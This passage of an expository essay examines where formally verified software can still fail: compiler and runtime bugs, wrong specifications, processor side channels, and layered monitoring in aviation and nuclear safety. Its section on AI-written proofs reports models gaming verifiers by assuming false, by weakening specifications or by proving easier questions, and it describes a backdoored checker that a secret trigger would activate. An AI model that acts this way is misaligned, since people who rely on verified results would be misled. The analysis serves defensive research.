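| Coq's kernel and the axioms CompCert adds | none that affected CompCert |
| Coq's translation into OCaml, and OCaml itself | none that affected CompCert |
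| The formal definition of C and the unverified front end | an array given 3 bytes instead of 4 because two variables had the same name |
| Expansion of pseudo-instructions, which stand for several real ones | wrong code for copying memory on four processor families |
| Printing of assembly code as text | a multiply-and-add instruction with its inputs in the wrong order |
| The assembler and linker, usually from GCC or LLVM | none listed |
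| The model of the processor and the rules for calling other code | in one offshoot, a wrong value for reading an invalid address |

The printing error, like the wrong verdict that Philipp's checker could print, came from ordinary code that ran after the verified part. Other errors were in specifications. Several pseudo-instructions overwrote registers (the processor's small storage slots) that their specifications left out. This did no harm at the time because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But somebody could have added an optimisation that kept important values there, proved it correct and still got wrong code.

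Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that researchers pay too much attention to Coq's axioms and its translation into OCaml, and that testing the assembly specifications against real processors would do more for reliability. The record supports them, at least for accidental errors. But they assume that CompCert's designers wouldn't deliberately exploit a Coq bug, and the same assumption may not hold for an AI model writing proofs.

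### Two faults beneath Lean proofs

In April 2026, three months before reporting the Collatz bug, Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. Its main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. According to Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a Claude agent tested the library without knowing it had been verified. The agent ran the program on altered inputs more than 105 million times in about 19 hours.

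The agent found no memory errors in the code that Lean had generated from the library, but it found one in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 for its own records. It calculates that sum with 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime therefore reserves only 23, then reads the file's contents into that space and overwrites whatever comes next in memory. This is a *heap overflow*, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

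The agent also found a *denial of service*, an input that stops a program from working. A 156-byte archive that listed several exabytes of contents made lean-zip request more memory than the machine had and crash. The ordinary unzip program avoids this by comparing the listed size with the size of the file. The agents who wrote lean-zip had proved nothing about the part that reads archives, so the crash did not contradict any theorem. Even a proof that this part returns the right files might not have prevented the crash, because someone would also have had to specify a memory limit, as Keel's developers did.

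In September, Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a mismatch between two versions of one string function. When extracting a one-byte piece of text at an extremely high position, the function's definition in Lean's logic returns an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. A proof command called native_decide lets users run compiled code and accept the result as an axiom. Trail of Bits used ordinary evaluation to prove that the piece was empty and native_decide to prove that it was not, then derived Fermat's theorem from the contradiction.

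Neither fault was in Lean's kernel. In Gopinathan's test, the heap overflow didn't make any false statement provable, and the theorem about compression remained true of the functions it described. In the Fermat case, the kernel correctly determined that the theorem followed from the axioms it had received, one of which was false. Lean lists that extra axiom when a user asks what the theorem depends on, and a checker that permits only Lean's three standard axioms rejects the proof. A second, independently written kernel would also accept the proof if it permitted the extra axiom.

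The distinction determines what people have to do after a bug is fixed. A kernel bug casts doubt on every proof the kernel has accepted, so users should recheck them all. The string bug affects only proofs that rely on compiled code, and the heap overflow affects running programs, which their owners need to rebuild.

The separation is incomplete, though, because Lean's kernel is a compiled program that uses the runtime. One of the three bugs that OpenAI reported that summer was in the runtime and still allowed a proof of False. Users can rule out such faults by rechecking the proof with a kernel such as nanoda, which doesn't use Lean's runtime.

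### Checking the compiled kernel of seL4

An operating-system kernel has no other operating system beneath it, so a proof about a kernel can get closer to the hardware. The best-known example is seL4, whose first correctness proofs covered its C code but assumed the compiler was correct.

The seL4 team could have switched to CompCert, but Colias Group (2025) gives several reasons against it in slides on the project. The code would run more slowly than with GCC, and CompCert's proof uses a different logic and a different formal definition of C. If the two definitions disagreed about some piece of code, both proofs could be correct and together still establish nothing about the machine code.

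Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), instead checked what GCC had produced from the 9,500 lines of C:

1. One tool translates the machine code into mathematical functions, using a formal model of the processor's instructions.
2. Another translates the C code into the same kind of functions, using the definition of C from the original proof.
3. A third tries to prove, with the help of SMT solvers, that each machine-code function does what the C function allows.

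The third step should fail if GCC mistranslates a function. It should also fail if the proof's definition of C differs from GCC's in a way that affects seL4. A verified compiler with its own definition of C would not reveal such a difference. The method therefore removes GCC from the trusted base without requiring a proof that GCC is correct, much as certificates do for solvers. Users must instead trust the validation tools, the solvers and the processor model. *Translation Validation for seL4* (Sewell and Myreen, 2013) describes the ARM model as extensively tested against different chips. In 2021, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* announced the first such result for a 64-bit processor design.

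The check works only at moderate levels of optimisation, and it omits hand-written assembly code and operations that control hardware directly. seL4's developers warn that faults may remain in both, in the code that starts the system, and in the handling of *caches* (small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data). They review these parts by hand.

### What a processor model leaves out

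Caches also show how a correct processor model can be incomplete. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on processors that predict what a program will do next. Suppose a program checks that a position is within a table before reading from it. The processor may predict that the check will succeed and read from that position before the check finishes. If the position is outside the table, the processor may read a secret and use it to choose another memory location to load.

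When the check fails, the processor discards this work, and its registers and main memory contain what the model predicts. But the location it loaded is still in the cache. An attacker can time several reads, find the unusually fast one and work out the secret. Engineers call such an indirect leak a *side channel*. A model that describes only registers and memory can't represent this leak, so a valid proof in that model that one program can't learn another's data may not hold on the chip.

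This leak hardly matters for a proof checker, because reading the checker's memory doesn't change its verdict. Physical errors that alter memory are more dangerous. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses certain memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value, and one changed bit could turn "rejected" into "accepted".

Carneiro considered extending a checker's proof below machine code, to the processor's logic gates or even the manufacturing process. A proof about the gates would help only people who use that chip, and outsiders could check it only if the manufacturer published the design, which most manufacturers don't do. Carneiro therefore chose to stop at machine code for Intel's widely available processors.

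Wheeler's test could in principle apply to chips too, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. Wheeler recounts that in 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor that a single factory employee could have created by adding as little as one gate. X-ray methods may eventually let people compare a finished chip with its design, if they can legally obtain the design.

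Compiler and hardware faults are easier to guard against in proof checking than in embedded systems, because users can recheck a certificate on another machine. They can run one checker on an Intel processor and another on an ARM processor, each built with a different compiler. A random memory error or a single sabotaged compiler is then very unlikely to make both accept a bad proof, though users must still trust that the separate suppliers have not made or hidden matching faults. A pacemaker or an aircraft running seL4 can't switch machines this way, so its safety depends on its particular chip and on testing and redundancy methods that long predate verified operating systems.

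## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even if the kernel, compiler and processor all work, a verifier proves only the statement it is given, which may not be the one anyone wanted proved. As noted earlier, Paulson had seen wrong models and axioms spoil far more work than soundness bugs had. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often such mistakes cause harm, because researchers have examined only a few verified systems closely. Their findings suggest that specification errors are a regular problem, but that false assumptions about the surrounding software do more damage.

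### Four kinds of mistake

A contradictory assumption makes every conclusion provable. In an example from Paulson, a theorem assumes that every z is nonzero, which is an easy mistake for someone who means that one particular z is nonzero. The assumption is false because z can be zero, so the prover will accept any conclusion drawn from it.

Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) demonstrates the same mistake in a program. Hax, a tool that translates Rust code into F\* for verification, lets programmers add assumptions. The program set one bit of a secret key to 1, then included an assumption that the bit was 0. F\* reported that the whole program was correct. Signing a message and checking the signature still worked, so an ordinary test would also have passed.

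A specification can also be too weak. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found an example in a program that uses Chapar, a verified database. One user uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded", and anyone who sees the post should also see the photo. The program confirmed that the post said "Uploaded" and fetched the photo. It then checked whether the post was empty, when it should have checked whether the photo was missing, so it could never report a fault.

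In other cases, a definition doesn't mean what its name suggests. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, point out that proving "mul x y = mul y x" establishes nothing about multiplication if "mul" means something else. The theorem would still be true if "mul" were defined as addition, for instance. Trying to prove other expected facts helps to expose the error, since multiplying x by 1 should give x, but this "mul" would give x + 1.

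Finally, the model of the environment can be wrong. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent each other updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. When an old update arrived a second time, a server applied it again and could overwrite a newer value. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the stated communication assumptions hold, but their choice of UDP broke those assumptions.

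### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues studied Chapar and two similar systems, IronFleet and Verdi. All three keep copies of data on several servers so that the service can survive a failure. The team found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications, deliberately disturbing network and disk operations, and checking whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others.

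| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol (the rules by which servers coordinate) | 0 | none |
| Specification | 2 | the Chapar check that could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | a build tool that missed a crash of the prover |
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | a server that crashed when a request arrived in pieces |

IronFleet, which its developers had verified with Dafny, came with incompatible library files that made the solver Z3 crash. Its build tool read Dafny's first message, which listed no errors, and ignored the next one, which reported the crash. The tool therefore accepted any program, even one that asserted False. Neither Z3's reasoning nor Dafny's caused this failure.

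Only two of the 16 bugs were in specifications. Neither made the existing servers misbehave, but they could let a later programming mistake pass verification. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang, and several corrupted data or returned wrong results. Fonseca and colleagues trace all 11 to wrong assumptions about the verified code's surroundings. If those assumptions count as part of the specification, 13 of the 16 bugs were specification errors.

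The study can't show whether such errors are more common than faults in operating systems, hardware or the core of the verifiers, because the team didn't look for bugs there. All three systems were also research prototypes. But the lack of protocol bugs is impressive, since the team searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for them. The team counted 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems.

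IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to recognise repeated requests. A client that gets no reply has to resend its request, because it can't tell whether the server received the first one. If the request is "add 1", the server must recognise the copy or it could add 2. IronFleet's server did this, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. They also proved that the specification allowed a single operation to leave a counter at any value.

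The developers said they already knew about the gap. They had promised *linearizability*, which means roughly that requests appear to take effect one at a time, in an order consistent with when clients made them. They didn't think this covered duplicate requests. Fonseca and colleagues counted the gap as a bug because applications usually expect each request to take effect once. The developers added a code comment explaining the gap.

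### Later evidence from cryptography

The closest later study, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a wrong definition of multiplication that undermined other proofs.

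Cryspen's own account of an older library, HACL\*, which Firefox and Linux use, is similar. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that developers found errors in the library's main specifications twice in nine years. Users more often found bugs in the unverified C code that connects the library to different machines. That code has about 1,800 lines, compared with 245,000 lines of verified F\*.

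Bhargavan also wrote on 12 February that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of libcrux, one of the two libraries that Kobeissi studied. Kobeissi disputes this. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) lists a post from the same day titled "We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code". Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as code. A wrong specification doesn't necessarily make the running program wrong, but a proof based on it doesn't give users the assurance they expected.

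Sometimes nobody has established whether a specification is good enough. *SoK* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) surveys the verification of systems that prove a computation ran correctly. Blockchains use these systems to process transactions. The best result the survey found for a program that checks such proofs was for ZKsync Era. Researchers had proved that its checker matched a specification, but nobody had proved that a checker meeting that specification would reject false claims.

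### Testing a specification

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) argues that nobody can prove a specification correct, because there is nothing more authoritative to compare it with. Developers usually just read it carefully, but they can also test it by deliberately breaking the program and checking whether verification fails. For example, if a sorting program still verifies after somebody changes it to return an empty list, its specification is too weak.

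Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, automated this test with 40 kinds of change and ran it on 794 Dafny programs. They examined some of the changed programs that still verified and found five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code on average. They had to inspect these programs by hand because a changed program can verify without the specification being weak, as when one correct sorting method replaces another.

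The test can also be slow. Fonseca and colleagues built a similar tool that made random changes to IronFleet. Depending on the function, it needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to find a way to disable the protection against duplicate requests without making verification fail.

Linking proofs together can reduce the number of definitions that people have to read. A system from the company StarkWare produces certificates that a program ran correctly. Avigad and colleagues proved that a valid set of data behind such a certificate implies a correct run on StarkWare's virtual machine, as they had defined it in Lean. They had earlier used the same definition to prove that certain compiled programs meet their high-level specifications.

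Together, the two results connect the certificate to the high-level specification, and the definition of the virtual machine is only an intermediate step. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, whether or not B means what its author intended. An error in the definition might make one of the proofs impossible, but it can't make the combined result false. People still have to read the statements at each end.

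### The formula on the screen

Even a correct statement doesn't help if the reader sees a different one. In 1998 Robert Pollack pointed out that anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof must also trust how the computer displays the theorem. The kernel works with an internal formula, and another part of the program turns it into readable text.

Some provers let users change how formulas look. A user could add a display rule that prints the number 2 as "3". The prover would then show the true theorem 1 + 1 = 2 as "1 + 1 = 3". The kernel's check would still be correct, but someone reading the screen would believe something false.

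Freek Wiedijk made this concern precise by calling a prover *Pollack-inconsistent* if it can display theorems that lead to a contradiction when typed back in. The prover in the example is Pollack-inconsistent because it would read the typed "3" as an ordinary 3. Wiedijk showed that many provers were Pollack-inconsistent and suggested a simple repair. After printing a formula, the prover should read its own output back and, if the result differs from the original, print the formula again in a more explicit form.

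This is unlikely to trouble someone who wrote the theorem and its notation. It matters more when an AI model supplies both, because the model's notation then determines how the result looks. The strict procedure in Lean's manual avoids most of the danger by having the user write the theorem separately.

### Proofs written by AI models

An AI model whose output must pass a verifier may also change the problem to make it easier. The model that learned to write "assume false" was part of AlphaVerus, a system that generates verified Rust programs. Philipp reports that a similar system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of its candidate proofs as unsafe. A third system, Clover, compares a program with its documentation and formal annotations, because Dafny alone would accept weakened annotations.

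Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes a less obvious version, in which a language model rewrites a mathematical question as an easier one and proves that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. Jones prefers models that lay out their reasoning, since it can reveal how they interpreted the question. He doesn't say how often the problem occurs.

A filter can catch a weakened specification if somebody has kept the original, but that doesn't help when the model also wrote the original. Miranda suggests that deciding what to ask may be the only part of the work that people can't delegate.

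A program can change the problem by accident. Sundance, a new SMT solver that writes proofs, ignored commands that remove temporary conditions. For example, a user might require x to be positive, briefly add the condition that x is negative, remove it and then ask whether a solution exists. One does, but Sundance would keep both conditions and answer "unsatisfiable". In Philipp's tests, the verified LRAT checker accepted Sundance's proof in a case like this, because the proof was valid for the conditions Sundance had used. To catch the error, a checker has to read the user's original file and confirm that the proof is about the same problem.

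Philipp also describes a backdoor that the specification for his LRAT checker would permit. The specification requires every certificate the checker accepts to be valid, but it doesn't require the checker to accept every valid certificate. An agent could therefore write a checker that rejects valid certificates whenever a secret trigger appears. It could also make the checker send the user's input to somebody else. Either program would satisfy the theorem, and Philipp's safeguards wouldn't detect either one because they check for ways around the proof.

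Philipp didn't build these backdoors, but the argument follows from the theorem's statement. A proof that the checker accepts all valid certificates would rule out the first backdoor, and a rule about where data can go would rule out the second. Somebody has to think of both requirements, though, and the existing project relied on benchmarks and 14 worked examples for the first.

Specifications from official standards need checking too. Philipp found a misplaced parenthesis in the standard definition of one operation on binary numbers. For another, which converts binary numbers to floating-point numbers, a literal reading of the standard gave different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs. In both cases, he used what he took to be the intended meaning.

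### Proofs about AI systems in the world

A correct statement is much harder to write for an AI system that acts in the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a design with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model. For an AI system that manages an electricity grid, the model would describe how power flows after a switch opens, and the specification might require that no line be overloaded.

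Andrew Dickson argues that such proofs can't give strong guarantees about the physical world and can at best cover rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that there are substantial gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. A proof can connect the specification to the program, but the other gaps remain.

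The proposal's supporters don't claim to have a perfect model. Their models can include probabilities and ranges, so that a proof covers many possible worlds. In the braking example, engineers could do this by assuming the weakest brakes the car might have. A runtime monitor can also test the model against measurements.

Supporters add that sceptics have underestimated formal methods before. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program proofs would never earn the trust that mathematical proofs do, because nobody would read and discuss them. Proof checkers have largely resolved that objection, because they can verify a proof that nobody reads. They can't resolve Dickson's objection this way, because no checker can compare a model with the world.

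A simple inequality shows how much depends on the model:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm occurs and the model is adequate) + P(the model is inadequate).

If a proof limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the limit on the overall risk is just over 1%. The real risk could be much lower, since an inadequate model doesn't always lead to harm. But a better proof can't lower that 1%. Engineers can lower it only by improving the model or its safety margins, and they have to estimate it from experience and testing.

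Another objection is that proving things about a neural network itself takes too much work. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls such attempts a "nonstarter". In one project, even for a toy problem, the work needed for a proof grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so a network ten times as wide would need almost a thousand times the work. This objection is much weaker against a system that treats the network as untrusted and checks each action the network proposes.

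LeanGuard and Tether already do this where the relevant world is a database or a file system. Dickson's objection is weaker there, because the software can inspect the database or files directly instead of relying on a physical model.

ARIA, a British government research agency, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI to try the approach on physical systems such as electricity grids. Dalrymple led the programme, which aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would use world models and proofs to check what other AI systems proposed to do. In late 2025 ARIA shifted its emphasis towards tools for writing models and proofs, and away from training specialised AI systems to use them, because general AI models were improving quickly. Better AI models may make world models much easier to write, but people still need evidence that those world models are right. Engineers can test a grid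 model against years of measurements, but they have far less data for testing a model of harm that depends on how millions of people respond to an AI system's advice.

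## Whether several layers beat one proof

Engineers who can't be sure of a model can add protection that doesn't depend on it. *Defence in depth* is protection by several layers, arranged so that one failure doesn't cause harm. The case for adding a layer to a proved system has four premises:

1. No single proof covers every source of failure.
2. A second layer covers some of the sources that the proof leaves out.
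3. The two layers seldom fail together.
4. The second layer adds less risk than it removes.

It is hard to dispute that no proof about a machine covers everything. Worn brakes and compiler bugs, for example, often lie outside the proof. Whether a second layer helps depends on what it checks. A monitor may detect worn brakes, but a second proof-checking kernel won't, because it only rechecks the proof.

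The last two premises are harder to establish, and an effort to satisfy one can undermine the other.

### Two engines without fuel

In February 2005, two of the four engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran out of fuel over Europe, although there was plenty in other tanks. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains how two layers of protection failed together.

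Two computers managed the fuel pumps. They compared their condition, and the healthier one sent the commands. Both had known faults that day, and the one judged healthier couldn't transmit its commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn the crew, but the computer that displayed warnings used this device's signal only if both fuel computers had failed.

Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had data from more sensors. If so, the designers reduced false alarms by making the second layer depend on the first. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the low-fuel warning always get through.

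Littlewood and Rushby would instead have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight. They recommend taking the conditions that a monitor checks from the safety argument for the whole aircraft. Individual components often meet their own requirements while the whole system is failing.

### When two probabilities can be multiplied

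Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail up to once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler.

Littlewood and Rushby call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. They call B *perfect* if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it is in use. Their result takes four steps:

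1. If B is perfect, the two channels can't both fail.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. The chance that both fail on a demand is therefore at most the chance that A fails on it and B is imperfect.
4. B is either perfect or imperfect whatever the demand, so knowing which tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this one. The two probabilities can be multiplied.

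In symbols,

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

If A fails on one in 1,000 demands and B has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

The rate at which two programs both fail cannot be found by multiplying their failure rates because, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Suppose program A fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs and program B on 1 in 100. If every input that makes A fail also makes B fail, both fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs, so adding B does not lower the failure rate.

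A given program either has a fault or doesn't. To give a probability that B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby imagine picking B at random from all the programs that the same problem and development methods might produce. A probability of 0.01 means that one such program in 100 has a fault.

This kind of uncertainty has an advantage over a steady failure rate when the system runs for a long time. A pair that fails at a steady rate of one in 100,000 demands has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100,000 demands. If B is 99% likely to be perfect, the chance that both ever fail together is at most 1%, however many demands there are.

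### Doubts about the numbers

Nobody knows either of the two numbers exactly, so their product is uncertain too. An assessor's doubts about them may also be connected. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether its developers misunderstood what the system is for, and then trust B less as well.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault that defeats both channels. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value, which is also the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about such faults. In the example, this doubles the bound to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improved A's failure rate and B's chance of imperfection to 0.0001 each, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. Further work on either channel would then barely lower the total unless it also made shared faults less likely.

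*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) examines what an assessor can conclude without knowing how the doubts about A and B are connected. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that A's failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 10⁻². The chance that at least one of these claims is false is no more than the sum of the two doubts, 10%. If both claims are true, the pair's failure rate is below the product of the two bounds, 10⁻⁷. The assessor can therefore be at least 90% confident that the pair's failure rate is below 10⁻⁷.

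The average risk can still be high. The two doubts might be justified in exactly the same cases, and the assessor has not said how likely failure would then be. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that A always fails and B is certainly imperfect, so the only safe bound on the average failure rate is about 5%. Both calculations are correct, even though this bound is 500,000 times the figure in which the assessor has 90% confidence.

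Littlewood and Povyakalo call the 5% bound very conservative, and a little more knowledge tightens it greatly. Suppose the assessor is also certain that A's failure rate is below 10⁻³ and B's chance of imperfection is below 10⁻¹. Their formula then gives about 5 × 10⁻⁶, though the paper reports 10⁻⁵ because of an arithmetic slip. An assessor may therefore gain more by ruling out disastrous values than by refining the best estimate.

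None of this applies if both channels are too complex for anyone to claim they may be perfect. This rules out many control systems, and probably any pair of large AI models checking each other. For such pairs, Littlewood and Povyakalo repeat the statistician William Kruskal's advice: "Do not multiply lightly."

### What a proof adds to a monitor

Testing is more useful for channel A, and proof for channel B. Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to show that A's failure rate is as low as about 10⁻⁴ by running it on realistic random demands. If B is like most programs, no practical amount of testing can show that it will never fail. A proof covers every input, so it is much better evidence of perfection.

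A proof still leaves some doubt about the specification, the verifier and whatever the proof didn't cover. Suppose an assessor initially estimates a 10% chance of a coding error in B and a 1% chance that B checks the wrong condition. If a proof reduces the first figure to 0.1%, the total falls from about 11% to about 1.1%, and the bound on joint failure falls by a factor of ten. A second proof of the same statement could remove at most the remaining 0.1%.

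Monitoring also makes the proof easier, because a monitor can be as short as the braking formula. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) combines monitoring and proof for aircraft with machine-learning components, ideally by using formal methods to verify the monitoring arrangement. The learning component "may still contain surprises", but they shouldn't affect safety.

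The weak point is the number for B. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but they admit that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the record of similar earlier products as possible evidence. However, Fonseca and colleagues found bugs around proved protocols, which suggests that a complete product deserves a much less optimistic figure than its proved core.

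### The monitor that blanked the screens

A monitor can also cause an accident by intervening when nothing is wrong. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was programmed to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible and therefore as a failed data connection. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays during the recovery.

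The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof of its code would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution here, and that the designers should have considered larger changes, such as a fault-tolerant data connection.

For a monitored system, they limit the risk per hour to

c₁(M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂(M₂ + R × P₂).

The first part covers failures that the monitor misses. c₁ is the loss from each, F is the main channel's failure rate, and P₁ is the chance that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss one. The second part covers false alarms. c₂ is the loss from each, P₂ is the chance that the monitor has a fault that could cause them, and R is how often a monitor with such a fault would raise them. M₁ and M₂ cover parts that the monitor and the main channel share, such as sensors.

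Suppose the main channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and P₁, P₂ and R are all 0.001, values that Littlewood and Rushby consider achievable. If we ignore the shared parts, the monitor reduces dangerous failures from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁷ per hour and adds 10⁻⁶ false alarms per hour. It is worth having unless a false alarm does about 100 times as much harm as a dangerous failure.

The calculation is much less favourable when a monitor's condition is only a rough sign of danger. In the earlier example based on Tether's results, users would see about 465 false alarms for each dangerous run the monitor caught. Such a monitor is worthwhile only if one dangerous run does more harm than 465 false alarms. A leaked customer database may well do that much harm, but a minor formatting error would not.

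Designers can also make false alarms less harmful. A doubtful sign of danger often justifies alerting somebody without justifying a reset of the equipment they are using. An extra fuel warning on the A340 would only have sent the pilots to a checklist, whereas the monitor on Flight 903 reset the pilots' equipment by itself.

### Careless teams and deliberate attacks

People may also take less care when they know they have a backup. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this "social shirking" in a 2004 article on why adding guards might make nuclear sites less secure.

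The product shows how much carelessness would cancel the benefit. Careful work on A alone gives a failure rate of 0.001, and adding B reduces the bound to 0.00001. If A's developers relax and A fails ten times as often, the bound rises to 0.0001, which is still better than careful work on A alone. But if B's developers relax too, and B's chance of imperfection rises from 0.01 to 0.1, the bound returns to 0.001, which is no better than careful work on A without B.

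One remedy is to judge each layer as if it had no backup. In the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), eleven nuclear regulators and technical organisations similarly recommend that designers first remove the faults they can identify, and not use fault tolerance to make up for a deficient design. Such a rule doesn't prevent people from relaxing, but it gives a reviewer grounds to reject a weak layer.

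Littlewood and Rushby's result assumes that demands arrive at random, but an attacker who can choose the input will choose one on which A fails. A's factor then becomes 1, and in the example the bound rises from one in 100,000 to one in 100.

That is a large loss, but two fallible layers can do worse, because an attacker can search for an input that gets past both, as the false Collatz disproof got past two kernels. If B is perfect, no such input exists. Assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does is very pessimistic for accidents, but roughly right for a skilled attacker.

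This makes proof more valuable against attackers than against accidents, where a very rare failure in B hardly matters. Philipp's system follows this pattern, with Z3 as the complex channel and the certificate checkers as the simple one.

The argument fails if the attacker can influence B, because B is then not a typical product of careful development and the figure of 0.01 no longer applies. An AI model that writes both the proofs and the proof checker would have that influence unless somebody else established that the checker was correct.

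### Where one proof is the better choice

Some problems leave little for a second layer to do, and a single proof that people have checked well is then the better investment.

Some layers don't apply to a mathematical theorem, which has no running system to monitor and nothing for a fallback controller to take over. More kernels can recheck the proof, but after a few good ones, the time is probably better spent reading the statement and its definitions.

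A proof is also better when an action can't be undone and its harm would appear only later. Suppose a company converts a database to a new format and then deletes the only original. Proving beforehand that the conversion keeps every record is much better than monitoring for missing records afterwards, because no later layer can recover them. A second check before the deletion could still help, as when Tether holds back an upload.

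Finally, some systems have no safe state. A reactor can shut down and a car can usually stop, but a small drone whose only flight computer halts will fall. Littlewood and Rushby note that a monitor turns wrong behaviour into a loss of function, so a larger system has to replace that function. Airliners often have spare engines and computers for this. A monitor that can only halt the drone's computer can't keep it in the air, so proving that the software won't fail is worth more here.

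### What safety standards accept

Aviation rules require extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Rushby explain the usual target with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible types of catastrophic failure and the fleet should never experience any of them, each type must occur less than about once in a billion hours, which is longer than any test can last.

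The rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe. A proof about software can't satisfy this requirement by itself, because the computer running the software may break. Aircraft therefore carry duplicate equipment to protect against physical faults, and engineers are increasingly interested in using it against software faults too. The case for layers is weaker there, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake.

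In 2006, certification experts from the Americas and Europe questioned whether careful development alone was enough for complex, critical functions, and suggested adding diverse or simple backups. ARP4754, the aviation guidance that Littlewood and Rushby discuss, allows a system that needs Level A assurance, the strictest level, to combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor. This closely matches Littlewood and Rushby's mathematical analysis, in which the simpler part must meet the strongest demands.

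DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis instead of some reviews and tests, but they must still run tests on the actual computer.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) goes further in letting engineers rely on monitoring. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to showing in advance that a complex function is safe, even if the function is commercial software not developed to aviation standards. But the monitor and the other protective components must meet the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires, so the standard shifts the hardest work to them.

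Nuclear regulators focus on faults that could disable several safety systems at once. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes how an applicant can rule out such a fault in the most important digital systems:

- **Diversity:** different parts of the system can each perform the safety function and have no common weakness. They may not share a power supply, or even a maintenance tool, whose failure could disable them all.
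- **Testing:** the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program, which is feasible only for simple designs.
- **Another approach:** the applicant explains which faults it addresses and why it works.

Formal proof can cover every input without running each one, but this list doesn't name it, so an applicant would presumably have to propose it as another approach. If the risk is significant and the applicant can't justify other measures, the plant must have a diverse means of protection. The control room normally also needs independent displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions. The NRC also warns about false activation. If an emergency cooling system starts only partly but reports success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if it had not started at all.

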